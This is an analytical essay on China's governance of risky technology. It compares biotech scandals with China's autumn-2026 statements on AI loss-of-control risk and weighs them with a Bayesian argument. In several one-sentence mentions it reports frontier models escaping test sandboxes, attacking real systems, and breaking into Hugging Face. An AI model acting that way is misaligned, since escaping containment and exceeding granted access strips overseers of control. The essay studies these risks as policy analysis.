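A case from 2025 is a better test of whether enforcement had improved. *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026) describes a six-year-old girl with a rare mutation that affected her development. Her parents contributed $860,000 towards a therapy meant to repair the mutation in her brain. Doctors at a Shanghai hospital gave it to her in March 2025, and she died seven days later of a severe immune reaction. The researchers published their animal experiments in *Nature* early in 2026 without mentioning her death.

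The trial did not need national regulators' permission because China lets doctors at major hospitals test some new therapies after a local review. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that the hospital paid a modest fine after the girl died, but nobody publicly punished the lead scientist, Zilong Qiu. *Science* and the website Retraction Watch revealed the death in July 2026, and Shanghai's Party committee and government set up a task force.

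On 13 November the authorities announced that they had dismissed Qiu and another researcher and barred both from government science projects for five years. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) summarises the findings. The researchers had failed to flag warning signs in monkeys, and the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial without enough safety evidence. The consent documents had not highlighted the risk of death. Two more deaths had come to light, in trials of therapies from other developers.

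The authorities punished the researchers less than four months after the death became public, but for more than a year before that they had done little that outsiders could see. The pattern resembles the He Jiankui case, except that the Shanghai hospital had reviewed the experiment and let it go ahead.

The regulation that took effect in May 2026 would have helped in some ways. It forbids hospitals and research sponsors from charging patients to take part in a trial, and requires hospitals to suspend research after a severe reaction. Hospitals must register each study with the national health authority, which can stop it. But a hospital's own committees still decide whether a trial may begin, and the hospital doesn't have to register it until they have approved it. National approval is compulsory only when a treatment moves from research into ordinary use. A patient in another trial like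 the Shanghai one could therefore still receive the therapy before national officials had evaluated it.

### Crops and viruses

Genetically modified (GM) crops are the best example of China holding back a valuable technology without waiting for a disaster. Chinese farmers began growing insect-resistant cotton in 1997. In 2009 the agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two varieties of insect-resistant rice, but it did not let farmers grow them commercially. Seed companies could not sell GM maize and soybeans for general planting until the end of 2023.

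Public distrust of GM food was one reason for the delay, and industrial policy was probably another. In 2013 Xi told officials to be bold in research and cautious in spreading the technology, and not to let foreign companies dominate the market. A slow rollout gave Chinese seed companies time to catch up. Waiting was also easier because China was importing huge quantities of GM soybeans, mainly for animal feed and cooking oil. The case shows that China does not always adopt a useful technology as fast as it can, but a country that delays frontier AI cannot simply import the strategic lead it might lose.

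The record on laboratory safety is less reassuring. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory, infecting nine people and killing one. Later that year the State Council issued national rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, so here too stronger rules followed a serious failure. But similar failures also happened elsewhere. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003, and foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research site in 2007.

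The dispute over Covid is much harder to use as evidence. Scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected bat coronaviruses and made hybrids of some of them, partly with American funding. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group said it still lacked data it had requested from China. Anyone who cites Covid as proof of reckless Chinese research is assuming that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. China's failure to share the data is better established, and is a reason to doubt that outsiders would learn promptly of a serious accident at a Chinese AI laboratory.

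Chinese scientists have also helped to write international safety advice. In 2021 specialists at Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University in the United States and a global network of science academies completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles on matters such as assessing risks before research starts, training scientists and preventing misuse. Because the guidelines are voluntary, like China's AI Safety Governance Framework, they are good evidence of what the people who wrote them think but weak evidence of what laboratories do.

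### Are Chinese scientists unusually reckless?

The gene-edited babies were a world first, but they are weak evidence about Chinese scientists as a whole. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, says in the Financial Times article *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the experiment "if they had the money and stupidity". China also has more researchers than any other country, so we would expect more scandals there than in most countries even if its scientists were no more reckless.

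Earlier work on embryos shows how quickly judgements of recklessness can change. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou published the first paper on editing human embryos, which started a heated worldwide debate, according to *CRISPR-Cas systems*. The embryos had an extra set of chromosomes and could not have developed into babies. British regulators approved embryo editing for research the following year, and an American team published experiments on viable embryos in 2017. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes a further advance using a more precise technique. The 2015 experiment now looks more like an early step in a contested field than evidence of a different moral outlook.

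Western scientists have also broken rules. Martin Cline of the University of California tried gene therapy on patients in 1980 without approval and lost positions and grants (Greely 2019). A closer match for the Shanghai trial is the University of Pennsylvania gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, died in 1999. Investigators found that the consent form had not mentioned monkeys that died after similar treatment, and the lead scientist had a financial interest in the work. But the university reported Gelsinger's death promptly, while the public learned of the girl's death in the Shanghai trial from journalists more than a year later.

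Scientists can also take advantage of weaker rules abroad. The US Congress blocked pregnancies with gene-edited embryos in 2015, and MIT Technology Review later reported that American researchers were looking for laboratories in China to do work they could not do at home. Some experiments in China may therefore reflect differences in regulation more than the values of Chinese scientists.

The evidence supports Drexel and Kelley's claims about secrecy better than their claims about reckless ambition. In both gene-editing cases, the people in charge hid important facts. Kelley said that China's media drew no lessons from such failures, but Caixin, a Chinese news organisation, covered the girl's death in detail in the summer of 2026, and the birth of the gene-edited babies led to a new criminal offence. Drexel has since written of China's "demonstrated willingness to experiment with genetically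 enhancing its population". The He Jiankui case does not support this, because he hid his work from the state and the state put him in prison. China's coercive birth-control policies are better evidence of the government's values, since the government adopted them, but they are weak evidence of how carefully Chinese scientists handle dangerous research.

### Why AI is a harder case

Banning gene-edited babies was easy, judged by the six questions asked about climate change. Experts largely agreed that the experiment was wrong, and China gave up no important industry or weapon by forbidding it. Biberman explains in *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that other kinds of biotechnology have military value. Edited babies, however, would give an army no advantage for decades, if ever. Frontier AI is more like China's booming gene therapy industry, where the state wants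 both safety and rapid growth.

The He Jiankui case also gave the government a clear warning. The experiment involved only a few families, He announced it himself, and officials had time to write a law before anyone was known to have repeated it. An AI system might escape human control without such a warning, or the company involved might hide it, as the Shanghai researchers did. China wrote its AI filing rules without waiting for a comparable disaster, but those rules mostly concern chatbot output.

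The biotechnology record suggests that if a Chinese AI company caused a serious accident and the public found out, the government would punish people within months and might create a new crime within a few years. The record gives much less reason to trust the checks meant to prevent the accident. The AI ethics rules of April 2026 rely heavily on universities and companies to review their own projects, and that kind of check failed in Shenzhen and Shanghai.

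## A worked case: China's response to calls to slow AI, September to November 2026

China's record on climate change and biotechnology gives observers a starting estimate, which they should revise as new evidence appears. In the autumn of 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI as fearmongering, the minister of state security listed AI's dangers without mentioning extinction, and the Party's theory journal then warned that AI could threaten human survival. A writer could support very different views of what China thinks by choosing which of these statements to quote.

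### The order of events

Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, named five kinds of AI risk at a press conference on 1 September, before the American calls to slow AI. According to 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI currently faces five main security risks"), a state television report, Wang said that frontier models had got round sandboxes and attacked real systems during safety tests, and that the risk of "extreme loss of control" therefore called for high vigilance.

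On 8 September the American news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. The *Global Times* relayed the story to Chinese readers under a headline about a "doomsday warning", which Cowhig (2026) translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier on 12 September.

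Chen Yixin's essay appeared on 13 September, and TC260 released Framework 3.0 the next day. By 15 September the foreign ministry had complained of fearmongering and the *Global Times* had called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic. Xi and Trump met in Washington on 24 September. The warning in *Qiushi* appeared on 16 November, three days before they met again in Shenzhen.

Chen's essay came out one day after Amodei's, and Framework 3.0 came out two days after. A minister's magazine essay and a standards committee's framework take longer than that to write and approve, and TC260 publishes its framework every September. Both are therefore evidence of what Chinese officials already thought, rather than of how they responded to Amodei.

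| Date (2026) | Who spoke, and to whom | Cost to the speaker | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Wang Lihong of the CAC, to Chinese journalists | Low | Shared worry |
| By 15 September | Foreign ministry, to foreign governments and press | None | None, since all four predict it |
| By 14 September | *Global Times*, to a mass readership | None | None, for the same reason |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, to officials and cybersecurity specialists | None | Control-first |
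| 14 September | TC260, to Chinese regulators and developers | Low, because the framework is voluntary | Shared worry |
| 24 September | Xi, to Trump | Low, unless China reports its own accidents | Diplomatic or shared worry |
| 16 November | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, to Party officials | Low | Shared worry, with some diplomacy |
| 19 November | Xi, to Trump and other Asia-Pacific leaders | Low | Diplomatic or shared worry |

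Nobody in the table gave up much by saying what they said, so an observer has to rely on small differences in how likely a concerned or unconcerned speaker would be to make each statement. Even Wang's statement, which sounds the most like Amodei, is ambiguous. Under the fifth risk, "technology hegemony", Wang accused unnamed countries of fabricating test reports to smear other countries' models. Weeks earlier, British testers had reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got round their sandbox. Wang did not say which reports were false, but a regulator who feared loss of control would normally want foreign testers to keep looking for it in Chinese models.

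### Rejecting a plan and rejecting a risk

Amodei asked for China's cooperation on terms that any Chinese government would have found hard to accept, because China would have had to slow down under a plan meant to keep it behind. The News International notes that Amodei wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and still supported export controls on advanced chips. Some analysts already regard those controls as a slowdown that America has imposed on China alone.

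Even a Chinese leadership that was terrified of losing control of AI would almost certainly have refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leadership that ranked the danger high would reject such a plan 95% of the time, and one that did not would reject it 98% of the time. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that the leadership ranks the danger high should then lower that estimate to 29%. Headlines about the refusal therefore reported on diplomacy and gave almost no evidence of how worried Beijing is.

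The ministry's wording is slightly more informative. It warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, when it could have said that China shared the concern but not the terms. People usually accuse others of fearmongering when they think the fear is exaggerated, so this counts slightly against the shared-worry reading. However, the foreign ministry's job is to answer foreigners, and it has no particular expertise in what AI can do. Trump was blunter about the risk itself, calling the fear of extinction a "hoax" in the same month.

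The *Global Times* also treated the warning and the plan differently. On 10 September it reported the Anthropic researchers' fears as news. It attacked Anthropic only after Amodei had proposed a plan that involved China, which suggests that it objected to the plan. This is modest evidence, because a popular newspaper may have reported the fears simply because they made a good doomsday story.

There is better evidence that slowing down was not itself a taboo subject. In late October a governance forum in Xiong'an, near Beijing, invited Nicolas Miailhe, who co-leads the organisation AI Safety Connect. The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) interviewed him for *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("Miailhe: If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), and the website of *China Youth Daily* reposted the interview. He said that the world must slow the AI race to gain time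 for better governance, and that China and the United States would first have to agree on what not to do, because no country has much reason to slow down if one of them refuses to be bound.

Six weeks after the ministry's complaint, Chinese editors were willing to print a call for slower AI. Miailhe was safe to quote, as a foreigner who praised Framework 3.0 and asked for equal limits on both countries. The interview is weak evidence that officials agree, but it does show that reading the reply to Amodei as a rejection of every possible slowdown goes too far.

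Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. He was referring to Framework 3.0's treatment of agents, cyber risks and self-improving AI, so the common ground is about what the risks are. Testing whether they also agree on what to do would require offering Beijing a slowdown that did not lock in America's lead, perhaps by binding the leading American companies first. A refusal would be much stronger evidence that Chinese leaders are not very worried.

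### Chen Yixin's list

Chen's essay is the best evidence from these months for the control-first reading. The minister published it in the CAC's outlet *China Cyberspace*, and *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), in the French review Le Grand Continent, reports that other media in China and abroad widely reprinted and discussed it. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one of Chen's six risks was a threat to the security of the regime. According to the Straits Times, Chen put damage to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first, followed by cyberthreats that would make it easier to harvest sensitive information, and did not list human extinction.

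Chen took much of the essay's language from elsewhere, praising Xi's thought on building China into a cyber power and reusing phrases from Xi's July speech, as any minister would have done. Chen's additions are more useful to examine. In one addition, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chen named particular American models, writing that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the computer systems on which China's essential services depend.

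Chen and Amodei partly agree here, since both fear that frontier models will make devastating cyberattacks possible. But Amodei worries about criminals, terrorists and the models themselves, while Chen worries about America having the models. Chen's fear is therefore a reason for China to get its own AI and its own defences soon, rather than a reason to slow AI down.

Chen's job affects how much we can infer from the list's omission of extinction risk. The Ministry of State Security deals with spies, hackers and people who might organise against the Party, so we would expect its minister to put political security first whatever the rest of the leadership thought about rogue AI. The list also supports the case for giving the ministry more money and powers, so Chen had nothing to lose by writing it. On the other hand, the list had six items, and Chen was writing about AI in general, about two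 months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If Chen's colleagues had been talking urgently about AI that might end the human race, the minister would probably have included a sentence on it.

### Two summits

At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries shared a danger but that competition would hinder cooperation.

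A government gives up very little by agreeing to talk. The incident channel could become a costly signal, with installment costs, because each time Beijing used it to report an accident it would be admitting to its main rival a failure at a Chinese company. By early December there was no public sign that the two delegations had met. Ten weeks is not long for two large bureaucracies to choose delegations and agree on an agenda, and a first meeting might be private. If nothing has happened by the summer of 2027, an observer should take both governments' interest less seriously, though the delay would not show which of them was responsible.

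Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Trump opposing global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control. Xi sounded more worried than Trump on this occasion, but he gave up nothing by asking for cooperation and could expect to look responsible beside a president arguing against rules.

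The two sides then described their meeting differently (Thibodeau, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

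Perhaps Bessent turned a general remark by Xi into a specific promise, or perhaps Xi made the promise and Beijing preferred not to write it down. Either way, nobody can hold China to a commitment that only an American official has described. An observer should count only what both sides reported, that AI ought to stay under human control, and Xi had been saying that since 2023. Even a confirmed promise about military decisions would mainly concern weapons that people use on purpose, so it would be weaker evidence of fear that a model could escape from its developers.

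### The sentence in *Qiushi*

The most surprising text of the autumn is Qing Yuan's (2026) article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), in the printed edition of *Qiushi*, issue 22. Qing Yuan is probably a pen name. The journal used one, "Wen Ping", in July for a commentary on keeping technology a tool of humanity, as the newsletter Sinocism noted in its translation. A pen name would make the article quasi-authoritative on the scale used for the *People's Daily*. It ranks above July's article on the OpenAI escape, which appeared only on the journal's website.

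Qing Yuan lists dangers that cross borders. Criminals have faked recordings of politicians and used AI to attack city water and power systems, and military AI could misjudge a situation and escalate a war. "Even more alarmingly", Qing Yuan writes, frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. During a *zhineng baofa* ("intelligence explosion"), AI could develop goals that do not match human expectations, and there could even be major risks to human survival.

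Thibodeau translates *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion", the English term for runaway recursive self-improvement, but adds that some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The Chinese allows both readings, because people use *baofa* for volcanic eruptions and epidemics, and also for any sudden surge, such as a boom in sales. On the looser reading, Qing Yuan may have meant only the current rapid progress in AI.

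The rest of the article partly supports the stronger translation. Qing Yuan calls AI a technology that can improve itself, and says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, which makes the limits of their abilities hard to predict. Under either translation, Qing Yuan warns that AI could acquire goals of its own and threaten human survival, and the choice of word affects only how Qing Yuan expects this to happen.

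Thibodeau reports Matt Sheehan's view that no Chinese outlet of such high standing had warned of existential risk so strongly before. Comparing Qing Yuan's article with Zhong's from July supports that view. Zhong also mentioned a threat to human survival, but attributed the idea to Elon Musk and then gave Yann LeCun's reasons for doubting it. Qing Yuan states the danger directly, without attributing it to a foreign expert or citing a sceptic.

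Others reply that the article may express only the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown. The second point is correct but doesn't contradict Sheehan, whose claim was about how strongly an official outlet had acknowledged the risk. The phrase "Even more alarmingly" also goes slightly beyond acknowledging the risk, since it ranks loss of control above deepfakes, cyberattacks and military accidents. However, one phrase is weak evidence for a ranking, and Qing Yuan doesn't mention loss of control again when discussing what to do.

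On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published an extract containing Qing Yuan's remedies. Qing Yuan wants faster development of tools for detecting and responding to risks, so that governance can keep pace with the technology. Qing Yuan also wants regulators to leave industry room to experiment and to draw safety red lines that nobody may cross, but does not say where the lines should be. In Qing Yuan's view, countries should start building trust by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

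This is an odd programme for someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is close, because better storm warnings would do nothing to stop one. Qing Yuan may think the danger is still distant, or that nothing more ambitious is possible for now. The article gives some support to the second explanation, because Qing Yuan writes that rival blocs make full agreement unlikely in the short term.

The diplomatic reading could also explain the survival sentence. Immediately after it, Qing Yuan concludes that no country can handle such risks alone, and later criticises export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations. American policy looks worse if the danger is greater, and the article came out just before Xi met Trump. But deepfakes and attacks on power grids would have supported the same conclusion without inviting Party officials to ask why China is spreading AI through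 its economy so quickly. Publishing in *Qiushi* is also an indirect way to reach Trump.

Chinese companies also did not seem to be under any new pressure. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the leadership accepted the strong form of Qing Yuan's warning, it would want to examine these plans first. An order for Zhipu to explain how it would keep such a model under control would be stronger evidence of concern than several more articles.

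### Where two careful observers part

Two hypothetical observers, Ana and Ben, agree on all of these facts. Each initially sees a 30% chance that China's top leaders rank loss of control among the gravest dangers of AI. They agree that the reply to Amodei and the two summits should hardly change this estimate, which leaves Chen's essay and the sentence in *Qiushi* to consider.

Ana judges a text mainly by where it appears. She thinks Chen, who wrote in a specialist outlet, was speaking for the security ministry, which would have produced much the same list whatever the other leaders believed. *Qiushi* is the Party's top theory journal, and Ana doubts its editors would print such a sentence if the leadership thought the danger remote.

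Ben judges a text mainly by who signed it. Chen is a minister and signed the essay in his own name, so Ben expects its priorities to be close to the leadership's. Nobody of known rank signed the *Qiushi* article, and Ben can imagine an editor adding an alarming sentence that no leader had considered.

Their invented likelihoods might look like this:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's list, if leaders rank loss of control high | 80% | 40% |
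| Chen's list, if they do not | 90% | 90% |
| *Qiushi*'s sentence, if leaders rank loss of control high | 40% | 40% |
| *Qiushi*'s sentence, if they do not | 10% | 25% |
| Estimate after both texts, starting from 30% | 60% | 23% |

Chen's list lowers Ana's estimate only to 28%, and *Qiushi* then raises it to 60%. Ben's estimate falls to 16% after Chen's list and rises to 23% after *Qiushi*. Ana could now write that China's leaders probably share the West's most serious worry, and Ben that they probably do not. Their estimates differ because they made different judgments about whose views a text represents, before weighing what it says. Neither has misread a document or ignored an inconvenient one.

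An analyst who treated both texts as the leadership's view, using Ben's figures for Chen and Ana's for *Qiushi*, would end at 43%. One who treated each text as the view of its own institution only would end at 38%. So most of the gap between Ana and Ben comes from treating one text as the leadership's view and the other as someone else's. Both can defend that choice, but an analyst who makes it should say so, because a reader who sees only the 60% or the 23% can't tell how much depends on it.

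Ana and Ben would also both say that China will not slow its AI development on the terms offered so far. No text from these months shows the leadership accepting slower development. They disagree about how high the leadership ranks the risk.

Later texts could help show whether the leadership approved of Qing Yuan's sentence. If it did, other officials should start to repeat the sentence, as they repeated Xi's words in July. *Qiushi*'s website reprinted it on 27 November, in an extract on the challenges of governing AI. That shows nobody had withdrawn it after the Shenzhen meeting, but it isn't independent support, because *Qiushi* also published the original.

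The *People's Daily* essay *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up a safe and controllable system for AI development") is a better test. Its author, Zhang Hongshi (2026), leads a provincial academy of social sciences and had good reason to use the latest approved language. Writing on 1 December, Zhang quoted Xi at length and listed systems getting out of control among AI's risks. Zhang wanted high-risk systems to have close monitoring, audit trails and a person ready to intervene. The essay did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival, but it may have been finished before Qing Yuan's article came out, so Ana should lower the 60% estimate only a little. If Xi used the sentence himself, Ben would have to change his view much more.
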